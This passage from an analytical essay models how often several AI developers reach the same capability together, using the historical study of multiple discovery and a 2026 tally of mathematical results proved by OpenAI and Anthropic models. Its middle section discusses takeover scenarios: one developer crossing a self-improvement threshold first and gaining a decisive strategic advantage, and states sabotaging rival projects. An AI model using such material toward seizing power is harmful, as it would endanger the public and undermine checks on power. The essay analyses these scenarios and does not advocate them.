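| Rivals carry on as before | 1.1 | 71% |
| Rivals work four times as fast after three months | 2.8 | 98% |

The developers' prospects before the first success are the same in all three rows. So if six companies reach the same capability within a year, the time may have been ripe, or one company may have had a lucky idea that the other five copied.

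As with Feller's two kinds of contagion, we cannot tell from the number of arrivals alone whether developers influence one another. Suppose Pólya's urn starts with one red ball and five white ones. One ball is drawn for each of the six developers, with red for success, and returned with two more of the same colour, so each draw changes the chances for the next. The number of red balls in six draws has exactly the same distribution as the number of successes among our six developers with a correlation of 0.25, who never influence one another.

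Dates are more useful than counts. Chan and colleagues note that training a leading model can take three months or more, so a rival that releases a newly trained model two weeks after an announcement must have started before it heard the news, unless somebody leaked the method. Hill and Stein used a similar rule for proteins. The rule does not work for capabilities that a developer can add to an existing model in a few days, and these may become more common as developers learn to improve models after the main training run.

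In AI, an arrival is independent if it comes too soon after the first to be a copy, or if records show that the work was already under way. However, Bostrom notes that in the Cold War races the country that was behind often benefited from spying as well as from public information, so even a short gap does not prove independence.

Competition may also change which capabilities developers pursue. In the economic model of Bazzichi and colleagues, innovations arrive in a Poisson process, and each successful firm has a monopoly until the next innovation displaces it. AI makes ambitious combinations of distant ideas easier, but it also helps rivals, which shortens the monopoly. Beyond a certain level of automation, firms can turn back to safer combinations of nearby ideas. If many firms do this at once, we should expect more duplicates, although the model concerns the size of advances and does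 not count duplicates.

### Changes that would tell the mechanisms apart

Because different mechanisms can produce similar counts, the next table shows how the counts would respond to changes. It assumes that six new developers are as good as the first six, and that doubling a developer's computing power doubles its chance of a lucky insight or its speed through the small steps. The second assumption overstates the benefit of computing power, since some work does not go faster on more chips.

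| Mechanism | Six more developers | More secrecy | One developer doubles its computing power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent chances | Lone arrivals fall from 60% to 30% of successes | Little change | Little change in the count |
| One shared cause | Twelve arrive or none | Arrivals spread out if the cause was a published method | No change |
| Many small steps | More arrivals within the same few months | Small developers fall behind | It arrives about a year before the rest |
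| News spurs rivals | More followers | Followers arrive later | It leads, and those who can afford to follow do |
| News stops rivals | More duplicates before the news spreads | More duplicates | Little change |

The entry in the first row assumes that the newcomers bring their own resources. If 12 developers instead divide the chips and staff of the original six, so that each has half the original chance of making a given discovery, 59 per cent of the discoveries made have only one discoverer, almost the same share as with six developers. The number of companies is therefore a poor measure of competition.

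Secrecy offers the sharpest test, because its effect on duplicates depends on how rivals respond to news of a success. Hiding a success will produce more duplicates if rivals would have given up on hearing of it, and fewer if they would have copied it. *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) lists considerations for and against secrecy. A developer that hoards its innovations is the only one that can use them, but it gives up sales, may lose to rivals that earn more, and remains exposed to spies, hackers and departing staff.

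*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints a longer list of such factors, which the economist Robin Hanson made in 2008. The list covers what determines how far the best competitor in a field is ahead of the rest. Hanson thought that leaks and shared standards narrow the gap, whereas unequal resources and designs that depend on a few crucial choices widen it. He also thought that additional competitors bring the second-best closer to the best. In the single-insight model, too, going from six developers to 12 shortens the average wait for a second arrival from about seven months to just over three.

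### One leader or several

The stakes are highest for a threshold after which AI systems improve themselves quickly. Bostrom thinks a developer that crosses it well ahead of the rest could gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to achieve complete world domination. If several developers cross it close together, none may be able to dominate the others.

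*Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) summarises Bostrom's argument that whether one project ends up alone at the top depends on how its lead compares with the length of the "takeoff", the climb from roughly human-level AI to something far beyond it. Bostrom found that leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead. He therefore expected a takeoff of days or weeks to leave one project alone at the top, and a takeoff of many years to include several.

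If six equal developers each take three years on average to reach the takeoff threshold, and reaching it requires a single decisive insight, the chance that the leader finishes its takeoff before a second developer begins is 87 per cent for a one-month takeoff, 19 per cent for a one-year takeoff and less than 1 per cent for a three-year takeoff. If the threshold instead requires 100 small steps, the average gap between the first two developers is only about two months, and the leader is unlikely to finish even a one-year takeoff before the second begins.

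Bostrom adds that a second project can start in time and still lose. Suppose a takeoff lasts a year, with nine months of slow progress followed by three of very fast progress, and the leader is six months ahead. The leader reaches superintelligence three months before the follower's fast phase begins. The two count as a doublet by our definition because they arrive within six months of each other, but the leader may already control the outcome when the follower arrives.

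Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about much the same things in their debate, which they continued in person in 2011. Yudkowsky expected a small team to combine a deep new insight with published work and build an AI that could reprogram itself, a scenario he called "a brain in a box in a basement". He thought AI projects resembled separate species because they wrote most of their own code and took little from one another. Hanson gave the small-team scenario a small chance. He pointed to the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, whose team had the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing working by 1968 and used its own tools to make better ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s without having gained a dominant position. Hanson thought this was because good tools require thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community.

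In terms of our model, Yudkowsky expected a few large steps and Hanson expected many small ones. The idea that AI would be built in a basement now looks implausible, since the leading companies employ thousands of people and, according to Chan and colleagues, spend a larger share of American GDP than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme did together. Hanson could still be wrong about the leader's advantage, because the many small steps may now take place inside a few companies, and those companies' own AI systems may carry out most of them.

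Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissenting note to Grace's post, argued that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world unless the method is overwhelmingly better. He estimated that a team with a billion dollars would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everybody else. This was a strong argument against a small team in a basement doing so, but by the same arithmetic, a developer with 100 billion dollars needs only a 100-fold jump. Chan and colleagues think full automation could multiply a developer's AI research workforce 100-fold within months or years, though 100 times as many researchers will not produce 100 times as much if they are near-copies of one another.

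Writers in 2025 and 2026 still disagree about whether a short lead in AI would be decisive. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if progress is explosive. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) replies that progress may be continuous, in which case very advanced AI might defeat an opponent that has today's AI but give no decisive advantage over one only slightly behind.

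The size of a "slight" lag depends on the pace of progress. Chan and colleagues, who include academics and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic, cite estimates that imply a tenfold acceleration within about a year and a half of full automation, if no other bottleneck appears. They also cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by four months. At ten times today's pace, a four-month lag would equal more than three years of progress at the current rate. The follower would still reach every capability four months after the leader, so the number of developers reaching it within a four-month window would not change. Chan and colleagues warn that a state could turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, but they also think the spread of capabilities could help preserve checks on power.

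*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) points out that states can interfere with a project beforehand if they expect it to produce a decisive military advantage, and that the advantage would have to defeat a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) agree that automated AI research will tempt states that want to overtake their rivals, and they compare several powers attempting it at once to Russian roulette. If states sabotage one another's projects, or if the first to succeed disables the others, a low count will again mean that rivals were forestalled, but by force rather than by publication.

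Governments could also fix the number of competing developers in advance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) mentions proposals to merge work on artificial general intelligence into a single project, which would ease the pressure to cut corners on safety but might concentrate power. If that project succeeded, the lack of other discoverers would not be evidence about luck or ripeness. Merton's warning to research funders also applies to such a merger. If six independent developers each have a one in six chance of success, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one succeeds. A merged project that kept only one of their six lines of research, and did no better on it than before, would have a 17 per cent chance.

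## Results reached by one or several AI developers

Mathematics is a good field for testing these predictions because there is little room to argue about whether a developer has succeeded. A theorem has an exact statement, and developers usually supply a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. In 2026 AI systems settled a series of famous open problems, and the best-known results came from OpenAI, Anthropic or both.

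### Two proofs that VP ≠ VNP

The clearest doublet dates from 23 November 2026, when both companies posted proofs that VP ≠ VNP. In 1979 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of an n × n matrix grows faster than any fixed power of n. The permanent is a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs. The determinant can be computed with a number of operations that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, which puts it in the class VP. The permanent belongs to the class VNP, so the conjecture implies that the two classes differ.

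Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, a weekly column on mathematics and AI, describes the problem as a simpler variant of P versus NP that many experts expected to have to solve first. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元, in *黎曼猜想之后，代数版P≠NP证明了* (2026), reports that OpenAI posted 3 hours and 47 minutes after Anthropic.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Operations needed | 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)) | 2^Ω((log n)^(5/4)) |
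| Length of paper | 70 pages | 30 pages |
| Lean code | 73,000 lines | 440,000 lines |
| Named author | Claude | OpenAI |

The symbol Ω means "at least some constant times". If we set the constants to 1 and use logarithms to base 2, Anthropic's bound is n raised to the power (log n)^(1/3), and OpenAI's is n raised to the power (log n)^(1/4). When log n is 1,000, these are n^10 and about n^5.6. Both exponents grow without limit as n increases, so both bounds eventually exceed any fixed power of n. Anthropic's bound is higher, but OpenAI's also covers circuits that only approximate the permanent.

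The two proofs seem to use related methods. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that Anthropic's proof splits the problem into two cases. It handles one with an argument about matrix rank and the other with diagonalization, an old technique that constructs something different from every item on a list. Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), thought on a first reading that both papers compress the computation and then diagonalize. The journalist 张, in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (2026), reports that the papers share some ideas but differ at key steps.

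OpenAI almost certainly did not copy the proof that Anthropic had just posted. In September, OpenAI's systems took 17 hours to formalize a different proof in Lean, so formalizing one in 440,000 lines in under four hours would be remarkable. A copy would probably also have matched Anthropic's higher bound.

The short gap is still unlikely to be a coincidence. If each company had chosen a random moment in the same 30 days to post its proof, the chance of a gap this short would be about 1 per cent. More likely, OpenAI already had a proof and posted it when it saw Anthropic's. OpenAI says in its update log that it had the result by 6 November, though 新智元 notes that it has given no evidence. OpenAI leaves the question of priority to mathematicians.

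If OpenAI's date is right, OpenAI held the proof for 17 days. We don't know when Anthropic found its proof, so the discoveries could have been weeks apart, in either order. The gap between the postings mostly reflects how quickly OpenAI could publish a proof it had already finished.

The companies' chances were not independent either, and this case best fits a model in which chances are partly shared. Anthropic's paper cites more than a hundred earlier works, including a manuscript by OpenAI, which may be the one OpenAI published in August with weaker lower bounds for the permanent. Both companies were also interested in P versus NP, which made VP versus VNP an obvious target.

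### Two teams with the same model

A doublet from July 2026, which had a more specific shared cause, concerned unclonable encryption. This uses quantum states to stop an eavesdropper from splitting an encrypted message into two copies that can both be read once the key is revealed. Earlier schemes were inefficient or relied on unproven assumptions. According to UCSB's *An Open Quantum Encryption Problem, Solved Twice in One Day*, Prabhanjan Ananth and Amit Sahai, professors at the University of California, posted a proof on 23 July that an efficient scheme is possible without such assumptions. Seyoon Ragavan, a doctoral student at MIT, posted a proof of the same result 3 hours and 18 minutes later.

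Neither team knew about the other, but both had heard the problem at the same talk in Berkeley earlier that month and had given it to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Scientific American's *Two research efforts gave AI the same open problem* reports that Ragavan ran the model in two-hour stretches, checking and redirecting it after each one, while Ananth and Sahai used a system built at UCLA that helps AI models propose and criticise solutions. Both papers credit the model with the central ideas.

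If two teams solve the same problem with the same AI model, a historian would count a doublet, but the teams' successes are far from statistically independent. Suppose the model can solve one in five of the open problems researchers give it, and a competent team obtains the solution to a solvable problem 90 per cent of the time. Each team then has an 18 per cent chance of solving a new problem. If the teams were independent, both would succeed about 3 per cent of the time, but because they use the same model, both succeed about 16 per cent of the time.

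Ragavan had tried the problem without success a couple of years earlier, which suggests that the new model made the solution possible. Ananth was not surprised by the coincidence, since everybody had access to the same model. He said that when researchers now hear of an open problem, "the first thing is to see if GPT solves it". When many researchers do this, a new model can make many problems ripe on the day of its release.

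The three-hour gap was partly luck. Neither team could have been reacting to the other's paper, and Ragavan said the idea was only about two weeks old. If both teams had posted at random times during ten eight-hour working days, their papers would have appeared this close together about 8 per cent of the time. Many researchers now give their open problems to the same few models, so some near-ties are to be expected, and these are the cases that get news coverage.

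Two teams found the proof, but only one company's model produced it, so this case is a singleton when we count how many developers reach a capability together. The number of users who repeat a result doesn't show how many developers could have reached it.

### The rumour of September 2026

In September, two groups announced results about the equations of fluid motion within 12 hours of each other. The Navier–Stokes equations describe fluids with friction, and the Euler equations describe fluids without it. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in a finite time.

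Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes two announcements made hours apart. Just before midnight on 7 September, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced that he and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had proved blowup for the Euler equations when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. They had used several AI models, including OpenAI's. The next morning OpenAI announced that its agents had proved blowup for the Navier–Stokes equations, again with a smooth force, which settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems the Clay Mathematics Institute posed in 2000.

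OpenAI does not dispute that a rumour prompted its work on the Millennium problems. The company writes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) that on 1 September it heard that somebody had solved two of them. It had also just seen a new internal model's performance jump, and it set that model to work on all the Millennium problems still open. Nearly 100 agents proved blowup for the Euler equations without a force in about 50 hours. OpenAI then moved agents from the other problems to Navier–Stokes, and a group of about 10,000 had a proof on 5 September, 88 hours after the start. The company put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

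The dispute is over whether anything more than the rumour reached OpenAI. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports Buckmaster's allegation that OpenAI learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method for the full problem. Buckmaster also raised the possibility that OpenAI had benefited from the pair's work with its models. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, denied that their work had influenced the company's. OpenAI says that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was released. It also says it is unlikely, but cannot rule out, that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

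The proofs alone do not show whether there was a leak. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof uses a method similar to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, but both groups relied heavily on published work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had already proved blowup with rougher forces. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, and OpenAI had assigned separate groups to the versions of the problem with and without a force. The similarity is therefore weak evidence of a leak. The Euler proofs differ in both method and result, which is some evidence against copying, but does not show how OpenAI arrived at its Navier–Stokes proof.

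The rumour alone makes this the clearest case of news encouraging a rival. It was false, since Buckmaster and Alpöge had not solved a Millennium problem, but it helped to bring about a real success. OpenAI might well have tried these problems soon anyway with its new model, in which case the rumour mainly affected when the result came.

Unlike the VP ≠ VNP story, this case has a date for each group's work. Buckmaster and Alpöge had a Lean-checked proof of their Euler result by 22 August. OpenAI's agents cannot have finished theirs before about 3 September. The discoveries were thus at least 12 days apart but were announced 12 hours apart. Buckmaster and Alpöge had meant to spend longer on the writing, but published early because word of their progress had reached OpenAI.

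The Euler results are a doublet if we count blowup for the Euler equations as one discovery, but two singletons if we count blowup with a force and blowup without one separately. The two theorems differ enough that counting them separately seems better. The Navier–Stokes result is a singleton either way.

### A tally by developer

The other candidate for a doublet is the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Two computer scientists proposed in 1999 that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a standard logic puzzle with n yes-or-no variables, must grow exponentially with n. AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each announced on Monday 26 October that one of its models had disproved this. 新智元's *计算机领域天塌了！两大巨头同日宣布：世纪猜想ETH被证伪* (2026) adds that Anthropic's paper lists Claude as its only author. Самойлова's *Модели OpenAI и Anthropic одновременно опровергли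 гипотезу экспоненциального времени* (2026) describes the results as independent, and Aaronson credits both companies, so this was a doublet, at least by historians' usual standard.

Most of the year's other major results had one developer. *Mathematicians grapple with a 'very rapid and very unsettling change'* (Roytburg, 2026) covers two of them: OpenAI's disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about distances between points, and Alpöge's announcement of a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a claim about when one can recover a polynomial map's inputs from its outputs. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* reports OpenAI's proof that almost any network has a set of loops that covers every link exactly twice. Linford (2026) covers the autumn's Yang–Mills result in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* and its Riemann result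 in *A Riemann proof made with Claude arrives open to any checker*. The last entry comes from *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?*, a December 2026 article in Matemáticas y sus fronteras.

| Result | Month of 2026 | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture disproved | May | OpenAI |
| Jacobian conjecture disproved | July | Anthropic |
| Cycle double cover conjecture proved | July | OpenAI |
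| Navier–Stokes blowup proved | September | OpenAI |
| Exponential Time Hypothesis disproved | October | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory proved | October | OpenAI |
| Riemann hypothesis proved | November | Anthropic |
| VP ≠ VNP proved | November | OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Invariant subspace problem settled | December | Anthropic |

The tally has seven singletons and two doublets. Alpöge took part in two of Anthropic's three solo results, so counting by developer is rather coarse and leaves open the old question of how much discovery depends on particular people.

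We can estimate μ by treating the two companies like two historians searching separately for forgotten discoverers. OpenAI reached two of Anthropic's five results, or 40 per cent, and Anthropic reached two of OpenAI's six, or 33 per cent. If the companies work independently and all the problems are equally hard, these percentages are the companies' chances of solving any one problem, and μ is the sum of the two, 0.73. There would then be 15 potential results, six of which neither company reached. A Poisson distribution fitted to the same tally gives a μ of 0.42 and 17 unreached results, because it assumes many searchers instead of two.

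The figure of 0.73 is close to the 0.76 from Simonton's list, but nine results are too few for the match to mean much. With two doublets among them, a 95 per cent confidence interval for the share of doublets runs from 3 to 60 per cent. In the two-developer model, μ could be anywhere from 0.1 to 1.5, and the share of problems that neither company solves anywhere from 89 to 6 per cent.

We also can't tell from the tally whether the companies' chances are correlated. The estimate of six unreached results depends on assuming that those chances are independent. If both companies had also tried and failed to solve 50 other famous problems, OpenAI's overall success rate would be 10 per cent, but it would still have solved two of the five problems that Anthropic solved. The correlation between the companies would then be 0.30, a little above the 0.25 in the beta-binomial example. To find out whether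 anything like this happened, we would need a list of the problems the companies tried.

Such lists of attempted problems are scarce. When OpenAI announced ten more mathematical results in August, at a cost of less than $2,000 each, Willison (2026) remarked that there was no news of how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. The effort that began on 1 September is a partial exception, because OpenAI named its targets. OpenAI solved one Millennium problem that week, but it had moved agents away from the others, so we cannot count those as failures after a fair attempt.

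How the results were chosen matters at least as much as the small sample size. Hunt's *OpenAI Says Exponential Time Hypothesis Falls to 377 Math Results* (2026) reports that OpenAI released 377 mathematical results on 26 October alone. If we added them all and found no further matches, the share of doublets would fall from 22 per cent to about half a per cent. The nine results in the table all concern famous problems, and a near-tie makes a result even more famous.

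The singletons do offer some evidence on discoveries that nobody makes. The cycle double cover conjecture had been open for about 50 years, yet its proof is short and mostly combines methods that mathematicians had already tried. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland suggests that experts and students spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, and expects AI to find more "easy" solutions of this kind. On Price's tree, this would be an apple within reach that people had stopped reaching for. The case fits better with Simonton's view that many potential discoveries go unmade than with the idea that a discovery comes as soon as the necessary knowledge exists.

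### Finished proofs kept in reserve

In both doublets in the tally, the second company posted on the same day as the first, whereas gaps of years are common in the historical catalogues. The second proof tends to appear within hours or not at all, because a company that already has a proof can post it as soon as it sees a rival's, and a company still working on one has little reason to finish.

This is Merton's forestalling with a new kind of lag. Once a company posts a proof, its rivals learn of it almost immediately, so the useful time for a rival is between the discovery and the posting, while the first company checks the proof, formalizes it or waits for a good moment to post it. For instance, OpenAI timed the posting of its cycle double cover proof to the public release of GPT-5.6 Sol.

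We can estimate the delay between discovery and announcement for four results. OpenAI held its Navier–Stokes proof for three days. Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann hypothesis from 6 October to 16 November, according to 新智元, and the proof was public within about five days. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) dates the core discovery about the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) to 16 October, ten days before the announcements. OpenAI's own date for VP ≠ VNP implies a delay of 17 days. The two doublets, ETH and VP ≠ VNP, have the longest delays. We would expect this if a delay gives a rival time to finish, but four cases could easily fall in this order by chance.

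With one rival that finishes at a constant rate, the chance of a doublet is 1 − e^(−ν), where ν is the rate multiplied by the delay. Two doublets in nine results give a ν of 0.25. The four delays average nearly nine days, so the rival would finish a proof about five weeks, on average, after the first company had found one. This very rough figure illustrates how one company can be close behind another and most results can still be singletons. If the companies had waited five weeks before posting each result, the same rate would make 63 per cent of the results doublets.

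The September rumour complicates the model, because news can get out before anyone posts anything. A company that hears a rival has succeeded may search harder, and the rumour may include a useful hint about the method. The model has a constant rate of discovery for the company, so it leaves out both effects.

### Exams with a fixed date

Simultaneous results mean something different when an outsider sets the date, as in a contest. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived*, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the July 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students. OpenAI says its model scored 35 out of 42 points, the equivalent of five perfect answers.

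Nobody could have solved that year's problems before the contest set them, so any models that succeeded were bound to do so at about the same time. If none of them could have done as well a year earlier, we learn only that each reached that level at some point in those 12 months. If developers reached it at random times in the year, two would be four months apart on average, and three would average six months between the first and the last, but their contest results would still appear simultaneous.

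The exam may also partly explain the equal scores. With only six problems, models of rather different strength can all solve the same five and fail on the hardest. The result does rule out one developer being more than a year ahead of the others on this kind of problem. That is some evidence against one developer having a decisive insight that the others lacked, but it is about equally consistent with many small steps, a shared method and rapid copying.

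A fixed exam records failures, which a list of discoveries omits. In February 2026, a challenge called First Proof gave entrants a week to solve ten research-level questions that mathematicians had chosen beforehand. AI models solved more than half, and there were some that no entrant solved. Ten questions are too few to measure how much developers tend to fail on the same ones, and OpenAI says it chose the best of a few attempts by hand for some problems. But a series of such challenges, with every entrant's answers on record, would provide the missing count of problems that no developer solved.

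### Lags between developers

To measure the lag between two developers, we need the dates when each first reached a given score. Scores from a single day are less informative. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter comparison from November, gives OpenAI and Anthropic the same model score of 174. The two were evidently close, but we cannot tell who reached 174 first or how much earlier.

Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open-weight models, which anybody can download and run, lag four months behind the best closed models. With that lag, an open-weight developer would count as reaching a capability together with the leader if the window were six months, but not if it were three. A steady lag of this kind fits progress through many small steps or copying better than progress through lucky single insights, which would sometimes put a follower years behind and sometimes put it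 ahead.

None of the nine results in the tally came from an open-weight developer, and a four-month lag is enough to explain this. The leaders posted their proofs within days or weeks of finding them, so a developer four months behind would find the problem already solved. An announcement can stop rivals from proving the theorem themselves, but it can also spur them to build models capable of the same proof. A count of theorems will then include only one or two developers, even though several will have the capability a few months later.

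Published lags may still misstate how far apart companies are, because they compare models that outsiders can test. OpenAI proved the Navier–Stokes result with an internal model that it had been training since 28 August and described as "significantly more capable" than GPT-6 Astra. A rival's unreleased model could have been weeks behind it or slightly ahead, and outsiders could not tell which from the public scores or the dates of the proofs.
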